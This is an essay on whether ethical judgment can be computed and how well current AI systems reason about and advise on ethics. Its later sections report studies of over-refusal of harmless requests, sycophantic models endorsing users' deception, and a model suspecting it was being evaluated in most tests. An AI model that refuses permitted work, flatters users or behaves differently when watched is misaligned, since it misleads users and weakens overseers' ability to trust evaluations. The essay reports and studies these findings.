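A machine that replaces a person has to act before it has considered everything, just as the person would have had to. Its designers must decide how long it may calculate, how good an answer must be, and what happens when time runs out. Since no general method can determine for every possible program whether it is safe, designers should either prove the properties that matter most for their own machine or restrict what it can do.

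Giving the final choice to a person doesn't remove these limits, because a charity director can't search a billion billion combinations either. But checking a plan can be much easier than finding one. An AI could propose a set of projects, and the director could check that it stays within the budget and leaves no village without water. The director couldn't confirm that the plan was the best available without comparing it with the others. An AI that offered several good plans and showed how much of the search it had left undone would therefore be more useful than one that labelled a single plan "optimal".

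## Does ethical judgment resist being turned into a procedure?

Undecidability and computational complexity limit what a machine can do with a moral problem that has been stated exactly. Some philosophers doubt that people can state most moral problems this precisely. Others accept that a machine might reach the right answers, but deny that it would be making moral judgments, because it would not act for moral reasons, understand them or care about anything.

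### Rules that run out

Suppose a care home tells its staff to answer patients' questions truthfully. A woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is. He died four years ago, and she grieves anew each time a nurse tells her. So the home adds an exception for patients who will forget the answer. Then another widow with dementia asks whether her husband is still alive, because a relative says her husband wants her to sign over the house. She will forget the answer too, but she needs the truth now. The home could add another exception, but sooner or later a nurse would meet a patient it didn't fit.

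McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that however subtly someone writes a code of conduct, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong even to them. They need not have changed their mind, because the code never fully captured what they thought. McDowell followed Aristotle in holding that generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. In his view, a good person relies instead on a trained sensitivity to what each situation requires. If a kind person on the way to a party learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort, they see the friend's trouble as the fact that matters and miss the party. A rule that ranks friends above parties couldn't replace this sensitivity, because on another evening the friend might want to be left alone.

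McDowell used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that judgment can be consistent without rules. In the example, a pupil told to keep adding 2 gives the expected numbers up to 1000 and then writes 1004 and 1008. The answers up to 1000 fitted both the teacher's rule and the pupil's odd version of it. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, people agree partly because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. He thought this shared sense could also keep moral judgment consistent where nobody can write down a rule.

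That conclusion removes one reason for thinking that a complete moral code must exist, but it doesn't show that no such code exists. McDowell's case against one rested mainly on how implausible it seems to anyone who considers it without prejudice. The arithmetic example also gives little reason to rule out machines, since a pocket calculator adds 2 correctly without sharing any human sense of similarity.

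The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that robots, including autonomous weapons, cannot exercise moral judgment because nobody can reduce it to a list of principles. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) explains this argument from uncodifiability, but its author disputes that a robot would need such a list, because a programmer can make a machine learn from sample cases, and might one day copy the workings of a human brain, without writing down any moral principles.

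A trained model is a program, and in that sense a finite set of rules, but it may consist of billions of numbers that no nurse could read or apply. McDowell's observation is good evidence that no code a person could write and follow, including a program of hand-written rules such as Lanzarone and Gobbo's, could give the right verdict in every case. It is much weaker evidence about the verdicts a trained model could give.

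### Reasons that change direction

W. D. Ross, whose list of duties inspired GenEth, thought that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, denies that a consideration has to count the same way every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who knows they have taken the drug, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

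Reasons for action can change direction too. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Reasons can also disappear. In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Nate Jackson (2016) recalls Dancy's example of a borrowed book. Borrowing a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if it turns out to be stolen.

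Programs that always count a given consideration for an act, or always against it, can't handle such cases. JEREMY, which is based on Bentham's theory, adds pleasure to the total whatever its source. If a carer enjoys frightening a patient, that enjoyment raises the total, although most people would think it makes the act worse. The program might still reach the right verdict because of the patient's fear, but it would have wrongly counted the carer's enjoyment in the act's favour.

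A programmer could respond with a rule for when a reason changes direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that reasons can vary from case to case and still follow a regular pattern. Kant arguably thought that contributing to someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the moral law allows both that happiness and the means of getting it. Similarly, a program could treat having borrowed something as a reason to return it unless the lender had no right to it. Dancy has replied that any principles that survived would be "cosmic accidents", on which morality did not depend. That objection matters a good deal in a dispute about the nature of morality, but a programmer needs only principles that are true and that somebody can find.

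### Patterns without a written rule

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that there must be a pattern to find in ethical judgments. They describe a person who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that only breaking the promise could save a life, and judges the act right. After learning that many more people died as a result, the person judges it wrong again. Each change of judgment responds to a new fact.

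People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts, often in ways that other speakers accept. Jackson and his co-authors argued that nobody could do this if wrong acts had nothing in common. Dancy had already answered a similar charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepted that people learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that the instances must resemble one another in a way that only a believer in principles could accept. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives a limited defence of the view that wrong acts have no natural feature in common.

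Both sides could be partly right, as a comparison with weeds suggests. No botanical feature separates weeds from other plants, so a botanist who knew nothing about gardeners couldn't tell which plants were weeds. Yet anyone can learn to recognise weeds by watching what gardeners pull up. Perhaps wrong acts also form a pattern only in relation to human concerns. A machine could still learn that pattern from a large enough record of human judgments, which is roughly what developers give a language model.

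The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this on a small scale in 2006. He trained simple neural networks on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, with details such as motive and consequences, and labelled each case acceptable or unacceptable. The networks could then classify new cases although nobody had given them a moral rule. Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate principles, even though this result seems to support particularism. One of his reasons was that people revising their judgments may find they have given opposite verdicts on two cases that differ in a single feature. They then have to consider whether that feature should matter, and their answer is at least the beginning of a principle.

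His later paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, questions Dancy's suggestion that neural networks show how people could classify cases as particularism requires. It relies on the idea of a surveyable standard, one whose length and complexity are limited. "Uncodifiable" can mean that no surveyable standard captures good moral judgment, or that no program can reproduce it. The first claim may be true, but it doesn't imply the second, because a trained network doesn't have to be surveyable.

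Guarini's networks handled a narrow set of cases that a person had already described in suitable terms, so they showed only that learning without written moral rules is possible. When a machine learns from cases, as Wittgenstein's pupil does, its verdicts may match people's on every case tried so far and differ on the next one. McDowell is confident that other people won't diverge in this way because they share a human nature and way of life, which a machine doesn't. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as tests on unfamiliar cases or an understanding of how the model works. The objection from uncodifiability gives less reason to doubt that a machine can reach right verdicts than to doubt any assurance that it will keep reaching them.

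### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument applies even to a machine that gives correct verdicts. They distinguished three kinds of mistake: missing a relevant fact, misjudging the facts morally, and carrying out a sound decision badly. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the hypothetical example of a human soldier with good moral judgment who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misses things. In the same example, an autonomous weapon with no moral judgment attacks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors accept that such a comparison has force, but still see a serious moral objection to the weapon, because it doesn't kill for a moral reason.

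Purves and his co-authors compare an autonomous weapon to a racist who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated by that group invades his own, he enlists, fights in a just war and obeys all its rules. Most people would still find it disturbing to send him. They would also hesitate to send a soldier who felt nothing about killing, and Purves and his co-authors think a machine is at best like that soldier. They don't conclude that armies may never use autonomous weapons, since the objection could be outweighed if the weapons were much better than people at avoiding wrongful deaths.

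*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that the racist acts for a bad reason, which a machine without reasons can't do. Real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reason, so it may be better to use a weapon that can't act for the wrong one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the original argument. Another problem for the argument is that machines do many important things without reasons of their own. A smoke alarm that wakes a family has no concern for them, but nobody thinks their rescue is worse for that. The people who designed and installed the alarm had good reasons, and that seems to be enough.

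The objection is more persuasive for decisions to kill, because a person's life may deserve somebody's consideration when it is taken. That would be a reason to keep a human decision-maker in those cases. The objection counts mainly against the claim that the machine understands what it is doing. It wouldn't show that the machine's verdicts were wrong, or that they failed to change when the relevant facts changed.

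The argument is much weaker against an assistant that only gives advice. Suppose the daughter whose father has dementia asks an assistant about hiding a tracker in his coat, and it suggests talking to him first. If she talks to him because she sees that he is entitled to a say, she acts for the right reason, whether or not the assistant had one, just as she would if the suggestion had come from a leaflet. But if she talks to him only because the assistant told her to, she may lack the right reason herself.

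### Taking an adviser's word

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills allowed that someone might come to know that an act is wrong by trusting another person, but argued that this wouldn't be enough for them to understand why it is wrong. Understanding takes several abilities, including explaining the reasons in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion when the reasons change. Hills thought people should usually try to gain this understanding instead of relying on somebody else's verdict, partly because a fully praiseworthy act is done for the reasons that make it right.

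The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who learns from Solomon that a treaty is unjust. If the parties later amend the treaty, the person has to ask Solomon again, unless they know what was wrong with the first version. A politician who depended on an AI in the same way would be helpless whenever the AI was unavailable, and would have no way to notice a bad answer.

Two philosophers have defended trusting moral advice. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people often have good reason to seek it, for instance when they suspect that their own interests are distorting their view. A manager choosing between a friend and a stranger for promotion may do well to ask a colleague and accept the answer. David Enoch argued in 2014 that if somebody else is more likely to be right, relying on one's own judgment puts other people at greater risk of being wronged. On his view, a leader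 deciding whether to start a war shouldn't increase that risk just to make up his own mind.

Enoch's argument is convincing when the stakes are high and the adviser is more reliable. Showing that an AI is more reliable is difficult, because it requires cases in which people know the right moral answer independently. Neither defence shows that a bare verdict passes on understanding, so Hills's main point still holds, but only against advisers that give bare verdicts. Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO gave engineers earlier cases and relevant rules, and left the verdict to them. An adviser can likewise give reasons, offer a contrasting case and ask what the user thinks. As McDowell noted, people learn to judge from a few examples and some discussion of why those were the right things to do.

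This can work even if the adviser understands nothing. The reason in a language model's output may have played no part in producing its answer, but the daughter can still judge it. If the reason is that her father would be humiliated to find the tracker, she knows him well enough to tell whether that is true.

### Feeling and consciousness

In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) describe a common and plausible worry that robots will lack mental capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. Empathy might be necessary for noticing that something is wrong, caring about it, or understanding it.

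Noticing is the part of ethical judgment that is easiest to separate from feeling. A nurse's sympathy may draw her attention to a patient who says she is fine but has stopped eating, but software could be trained to pick up the same signs. A person who has never had a migraine can likewise learn from sufferers that bright light makes it worse. Feelings also mislead. Frank and Klincewicz mention in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (2016) that people's empathy and willingness to help each individual decline as the number in need increases. A machine might not have this bias, though one trained on human judgments could learn it.

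Whether moral judgment requires caring is more controversial. Some research suggests that psychopaths can tell right from wrong much as other people do, but aren't moved by the difference. Philosophers called motivational internalists hold that a real moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, so a psychopath who calls stealing wrong is only repeating what others would say. Externalists think the psychopath does judge that stealing is wrong, but doesn't care. If this research is right, a person can give correct verdicts without the usual feelings, and perhaps a machine can too. But indifference would be dangerous in either, because an agent with no motive to avoid an act may do it even when it knows the act is wrong.

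Functionalists reply that a machine could have feelings. They hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it makes a person do. On this account, fear is a state that is caused by threats, focuses attention on them, and prompts escape. A machine, whatever it was made of, would have something like sympathy if people's distress held its attention and made it try to relieve it.

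Many philosophers object that a machine could have all of this organisation without being conscious. They may be right, and no experiment has settled the matter. But two agents organised in exactly the same way will give the same verdicts in the same situations, even if only one of them is conscious, so consciousness as such can't be what makes the difference to the verdict. Without consciousness, though, a machine might not understand grief or pain, just as a person blind from birth may know a great deal about colour but not what it is like to see it.

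### What a moral judgment would be

Whether a machine can make a moral judgment also depends on what a moral judgment is, a question for metaethics. Frank and Klincewicz argue that engineers who want to build such a machine have to take a position on this, at least provisionally. The main positions explain the claim that it is wrong to hide the tracker quite differently.

| View | What the claim is | What a machine would have to do |
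|---|---|---|
| Realism | A belief about a moral fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks | Detect the fact or its effects |
| Expressivism | An expression of disapproval | Disapprove, or else predict what people disapprove of |
| Relativism | A belief about what a particular society's standards forbid | Find out which society's standards apply, and what they forbid |
| Error theory | A false belief, because nothing is really right or wrong | Make false claims that people may find useful |

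If moral realism is true, an AI might serve as what Frank and Klincewicz call a moral microscope, revealing moral facts that people miss because of their biases and limited knowledge. People can check such an AI on obvious cases, such as torturing someone for fun, just as a biologist could check an early microscope on a thread that was also visible to the naked eye. But when the AI's answer to a hard case differs from theirs, they can compare it only with their other values and judgments, so it may be impossible to tell whether the AI has discovered a moral fact or made an error.

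On the expressivist view, there are no moral facts for a machine to detect the way a microscope reveals small objects. Frank and Klincewicz instead compare the machine to a weather forecast, since it could simulate how people form moral judgments, flaws included, and predict the result. But predicting disapproval is different from disapproving. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* presents moral judgment as the point where thought becomes practical, and argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own judgments. If that is right, predicting people's judgments would not be enough to make a machine good.

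Relativism seems to make ethics easiest to compute, because researchers can study a society's standards through surveys and other records. But someone must still decide whose standards count when a family from one country is in a hospital in another. Simple versions of relativism also imply that a person who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it was mistaken, so a machine built on them would classify any reformer who rejected the majority's standards as wrong.

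Frank and Klincewicz concluded that the easiest moral machine to build would produce sentences that express beliefs, whether or not any moral facts matched them, and would not need to be motivated by those beliefs. They preferred beliefs to attitudes partly because the programming methods they considered mostly worked on symbols and sentences. Language models have weakened that reason, since they produce "I hate stealing" as easily as "stealing is wrong". It is still difficult to make a machine that has the attitude. Frank and Klincewicz recognise that a theory's being easy to build into a machine is no evidence that the theory is true.

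Metaethical theories differ on what makes a machine's moral verdicts right. For a realist, the verdicts must match the moral facts, and for a relativist, they must match a society's standards. An expressivist needs another account of correctness, perhaps agreement with the attitudes people would keep after careful reflection.

### Whose ethics?

People still disagree about moral questions even when they agree on all the nonmoral facts. Expressivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes, can explain this easily, because two people can have opposite attitudes without either being mistaken about the world. Realists can answer that moral facts are hard to discover and that self-interest gets in the way. So disagreement doesn't show that there are no right answers, but it does leave people without agreed answers to check a machine against. A developer who uses one side's answers as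 the standard is therefore taking a side in the moral dispute.

One proposal is for the machine to remain uncertain between moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended a method that resembles an ordinary expected value calculation. Where the theories' values can be compared, the machine multiplies an act's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total.

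In the earlier example, JEREMY gave the hidden tracker 1.9 points of happiness and the live-in carer 1.3. Suppose an assistant assigns a 70 per cent probability to the view that only happiness matters, and 30 per cent to the view that deceiving the father is also wrong in itself, in which case the tracker loses *d* points. The tracker's expected value is then 1.9 − 0.3*d*, and the carer's is 1.3. The assistant should recommend the carer if *d* is more than 2 and the tracker if it is less. The method therefore gives deception some weight even if the assistant judges that it probably doesn't matter in itself.

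But somebody has to choose *d*. JEREMY assigns two points to one person being very pleased, so choosing *d* means deciding whether deceiving the father is worse than depriving someone of that much pleasure. The people who disagreed about the tracker will probably disagree about this too. If one of the theories forbids deception absolutely, *d* is infinite, and even a 1 per cent chance that the theory is true outweighs any amount of happiness. The probabilities are just as contentious. A Kantian and a utilitarian who each gave their own theory a 90 per cent chance of being true would get different answers from the same formula.

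Moral uncertainty therefore provides a procedure for weighing considerations but doesn't settle whose ethics the machine should compute. It also treats a disagreement between people as doubt in one mind. The daughter and her brother may each be sure of their view and want a say in what happens to their father. Assigning probabilities to their views doesn't give them that say. An assistant that only advises can explain that they disagree about whether deceiving him matters if he never finds out, and leave them to talk it over. If they ask it to decide and then order the tracker or hire the carer, it has to act on an answer one of them rejects.

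## How well do current AI systems reason about ethics, and what does their advice do to people?

An AI assistant that leaves the final decision to a family may still do most of the reasoning behind it. How much it does depends on its design, and philosophers were debating how to design such assistants well before language models could give useful moral advice.

### How much of the thinking an adviser takes over

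Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would take a user's values, such as protecting the environment or buying fair trade food, and work out what they require. For example, someone who wants to recycle an empty cup often chooses the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. The software would find out these facts and tell her which bin to use. If she couldn't state her values, it would infer a set of rules from her answers to questions about sample cases. It could also rank options by how well each one met her standards.

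Lara and Deckers (2019) objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that this leaves the user too passive. She doesn't need to understand how her values led to the recommendation, so if the software stopped working, she might decide no better than before. The software also gives her little reason to question the values she started with. This matters more for the woman whose father has dementia than for the cup, because which bin takes waxed paper is a question of fact. If she tells the software that safety comes first and it recommends hiding a tracker in her father's coat, she never has to ask whether safety should come first.

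Lara and Deckers wanted an adviser that works more like Socrates. The user proposes an answer, and the machine questions it. It checks her facts, points out vague words and gaps in her logic, tells her how ethical theories and common opinion treat the issue, and warns her if she is too tired or hungry to think well. It might ask the daughter what she means by "safe", or whether she would mind if her brother hid a tracker in her own coat. Once the user has decided, the machine can help her act on it.

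They also rejected the idea of a machine that people would simply obey. People disagree about which ethical theory it should follow, its designers could make mistakes, and moral views could no longer improve if nobody could challenge the machine.

| Kind of adviser | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| One that people obey | Decides, using values its designers chose | Carries out the decision |
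| Giubilini and Savulescu's | Gathers facts, applies the user's values and recommends an option | Sets the values, then accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Lara and Deckers's | Checks facts and questions the user's reasoning | Proposes an answer, defends or changes it, and decides |

Lara and Deckers hoped their adviser would have no built-in values, which seems impossible. Asking the daughter whether her father would feel humiliated pushes her one way, and asking how busy the nearest road is pushes her the other. A better reason to prefer their design is that it leaves more of the reasoning to her.

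One of their arguments is now out of date. They doubted that a computer could respond to a morally important fact that nobody had specified in advance. In their example, a man is about to cook some unknown animals that look like mussels when the animals speak to him. They expected a computer to go on treating the animals as mussels. A current language model would be unlikely to overlook the animals' speech, though this doesn't show that it would feel anything about cooking them.

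A general-purpose chatbot can take any of these roles, depending on whether the user asks for a verdict, help applying a principle, or questions. In *On Computable Morality* (2011), Blay Whitby asked whether humanity was ready to accept machines as moral advisers, and whether anyone should control or ban research on them. People began asking chatbots for moral advice before these questions were settled.

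### What readers think of the advice

People tend to like the moral advice they get from AI. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated a language model's explanations of why an act was wrong more highly than other people's explanations. The model still failed the test, because participants could tell which explanations came from it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with advice from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the New York Times. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

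These ratings show that the advice is persuasive, but they are poor evidence that it is right. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar notes that a response's length and style often sway its raters. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Appiah, who has to interest thousands of readers as well as help the person who wrote in.

### Scoring the reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), found that tests of moral competence in language models had concentrated on verdicts and neglected the reasoning behind them. *MoReBench* (2025), a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores the reasoning. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about advising a person and others about an AI acting alone. In one, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children sooner by bending the reporting rules. The researchers recruited 53 experts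 in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and weighted each from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (essential). Another AI model then judged which criteria a piece of reasoning met.

Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the intermediate reasoning that models produce before answering. In October 2025, 14 models satisfied on average 81.1 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those for logically weighing considerations against one another. Scores on the logic criteria ranged from 26.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Models' scores were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics and programming.

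The scores may be low partly because the researchers usually had only a summary of the intermediate reasoning from commercial models such as Gemini. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) compared 13 models' final answers on the same criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 75.1 per cent.

A score of 75 is also hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. To check the criteria, Chiu and colleagues had experts write about 500 words of reasoning on each of 30 dilemmas. Two sets of pieces that were meant to be good averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the benchmark's formula, where 1 is perfect. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and machines, but it suggests that 75 per cent isn't a mediocre score.

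Zhu and Lazar argued that models are much better at moral reasoning than the benchmark had implied. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for a dilemma. On 100 dilemmas, the lists that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, whereas the same models' essays had satisfied only 68 to 72 per cent. The models' lists also included many points that the philosophers' lacked.

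The philosophers' criteria were often too specific, or required two things at once. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 public criteria against the benchmark's instructions and rewrite those that were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter in a written dilemma, but weaker evidence that they reason well about them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points in its lists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either moral reasoning takes very little capability or, as seems more likely, the revised test no longer distinguishes good reasoning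 from a long list of sensible points. Zhu and Lazar accept that the method can't fully test whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it.

### Whether the verdicts hold steady

An adviser that lists every relevant consideration can still give a different verdict when someone rewords the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared answers to 22 dilemmas from several language models and 285 Americans. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they also favoured doing nothing more than people's did, even when acting would have brought more benefit. In a second study, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. The daughter could therefore get opposite advice from a model with that bias,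 depending on whether she asks if she should install a tracker or if she should give up the idea.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found that the problem persisted in newer models acting as agents. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three situations in which an agent either takes an action or doesn't:

- A chemical leak is getting worse, and the agent has instructions to wait for a legal review.
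- A confused elderly customer has turned down an upgrade as too expensive, and the agent's employer wants it to recommend suitable upgrades.
- A customer asks a financial company what it does with personal data, and the agent is supposed to send a link instead of answering.

The researchers tested each situation at five levels of seriousness and in five wordings that kept the morally relevant facts the same, running each combination 100 times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing only the wording shifted the share of runs in which the agent acted by as much as 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one situation.

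This instability means that two customers with the same problem could get opposite treatment because of how somebody had phrased the instructions. It doesn't mean that the models chose wrongly half the time, since both choices were defensible in these dilemmas. Some of the larger changes were sensible. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's pension.

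A model can also be too consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer how the company used personal data, however the case was worded. It did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. Libert and colleagues therefore also tested whether models changed their decision when everyone affected wanted the same thing and the rules allowed it. GPT-5.4 always did in the data case, though its verdicts were inconsistent when the right choice was less clear.

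Lazar is more optimistic. He thinks current models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and reports that irrelevant details hardly affect their ability to spot what matters in a written case. This is compatible with Libert's results, because a model can notice that a customer is confused and poor in every version of a case and still weigh those facts differently each time. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test by Lazar's group, found that irrelevant detail reduced models' advantage over people, but it used only 12 cases.

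Lazar's own results also show weaknesses other than failing to spot what matters. One study tested whether models' preferences were coherent, for example whether improving an option ever made a model less likely to choose it. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. Another study tested whether models would help people get around unjust or absurd rules when doing so would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as requests that deserved refusal, while Claude and Gemini distinguished somewhat better between the two.

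None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those models may well be steadier, but their much better results in mathematics are not evidence of this, because *MoReBench* found little connection between mathematical and moral reasoning.

### Why a good score is weak evidence

In Nature, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguished moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). A model can perform well by repeating what people usually say. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that models have in effect memorised the internet, including most published moral puzzles and the commentary on them. Testing for competence therefore requires cases unlike any the model has seen.

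Testing a model's moral reasoning also requires changing one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. The day of the week and the format of the question should make no difference, but researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short written reply.

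A model's stated reasons can't establish how well it reasons about ethics, because they may not be the reasons that produced its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Most people reason at the middle stages, but the models nearly always used the language of the highest ones, regardless of their size or the dilemma. In some models, the principle in the explanation didn't match the action the model chose. Judging such a model by its explanations would lead a user to overrate its choices.

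Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is publicly available. The figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of what the model will do when it thinks the situation is real. Short, neatly balanced moral dilemmas are probably easy to recognise as tests, since people asking for advice usually leave out many of the facts and tell only one side of the story.

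Even with better tests, moral standards would still vary between cultures and areas of life, a problem Haas and colleagues call pluralism. They therefore suggest an international effort to develop tests suited to different cultures.

### What the advice does to judgment

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed people one of these answers and asked them to judge a similar dilemma. People's judgments moved towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them.

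The finding about people may still hold, even though that version of ChatGPT is long out of date. If people follow advice without noticing, they won't correct for it when the adviser's verdict depends on how a question is worded. But the experiment used a dilemma that hardly anyone faces, and people may have followed the advice because they had no firm opinion of their own. They might resist advice on a more personal question, such as one about their own father.

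Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

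Here the AI reinforced a judgment the user already had, so calling the problem deference to a machine would be misleading. An adviser that applies the user's own values, as Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, could fail in the same way if it accepted the user's account of the facts. A Socratic adviser would at least ask how the other person in the argument might describe it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* to measure how often these conversations could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to do so, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of the troubling cases, Claude made firm moral judgments about people whose side it hadn't heard, or wrote complete personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Users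 gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they usually couldn't see what happened to users' relationships afterwards.

Advice that does little harm to any one person could still make a society's moral opinions more alike. Suppose 1,000 people each have to decide whether to hide a tracker in a parent's coat, and without advice 500 would and 500 would not. If 60 per cent of each group follow the advice of the same assistant, which always recommends against it, the number who hide one falls from 500 to 200. That would be an improvement if the advice is right, but if it is wrong, the assistant has led 300 people into the same mistake, and fewer people are left whose different choice might reveal it.

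Nobody has shown that AI has had this effect on moral opinion in general, and some evidence points the other way. In Libert's data case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered the customer's question, while Kimi K2.6 followed the employer's instruction not to answer it in 85 to 90 per cent of runs. People who used different models would get different advice, and at present so would people who worded the same question differently. Making each model more consistent would reduce the differences caused by wording, but it would also make people's moral opinions more likely to converge. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes using several AI advisers, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. This would preserve disagreement as long as people consulted more than one adviser and didn't just choose the one that agreed with them.

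### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that technology can erode people's moral skills much as factory machinery eroded the skills of machinists and craftsmen. Moral skills include noticing what matters in a situation and knowing how to respond, and people develop them by practising. If a technology takes away chances to practise, people get worse at making moral judgments and are less likely to become wise. Vallor's examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots, not chatbots. She also thought well-designed technology could improve moral skills.

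The argument fits AI advice well. A manager who asks a chatbot how to tell an employee that he has lost his job quickly gets a tactful message, but she doesn't practice imagining how he will take it. She may need that skill in the meeting, if he asks a question the message didn't cover, and she will need it to judge whether the chatbot's next draft is cruel.

There is little evidence that relying on AI advice makes people worse at moral judgment. Endoscopists found fewer growths without AI after they had got used to working with it, which makes it plausible that other skills fade too. But the experiments on moral advice measured only what people thought or intended shortly after reading it, and following bad advice doesn't show that someone has become less able to judge for themselves.

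To test whether AI advice erodes moral skill, researchers could randomly assign people to use an AI adviser that gives verdicts, one that only asks questions, or no adviser, and follow them for a year. They could then give everyone new dilemmas without help and see who noticed the important facts, explained their reasons and changed their minds when the facts changed. None of the studies described here did this, so they can't show whether AI advice weakens moral judgment, improves it or has no effect.

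The hopes for Socratic advisers are just as untested. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a working adviser in which several language models propose principles, raise objections and revise a judgment. It scored highly for consistency and for how well it justified its advice, but those scores came from within the system and don't show whether using it helped anyone reason better on their own afterwards.

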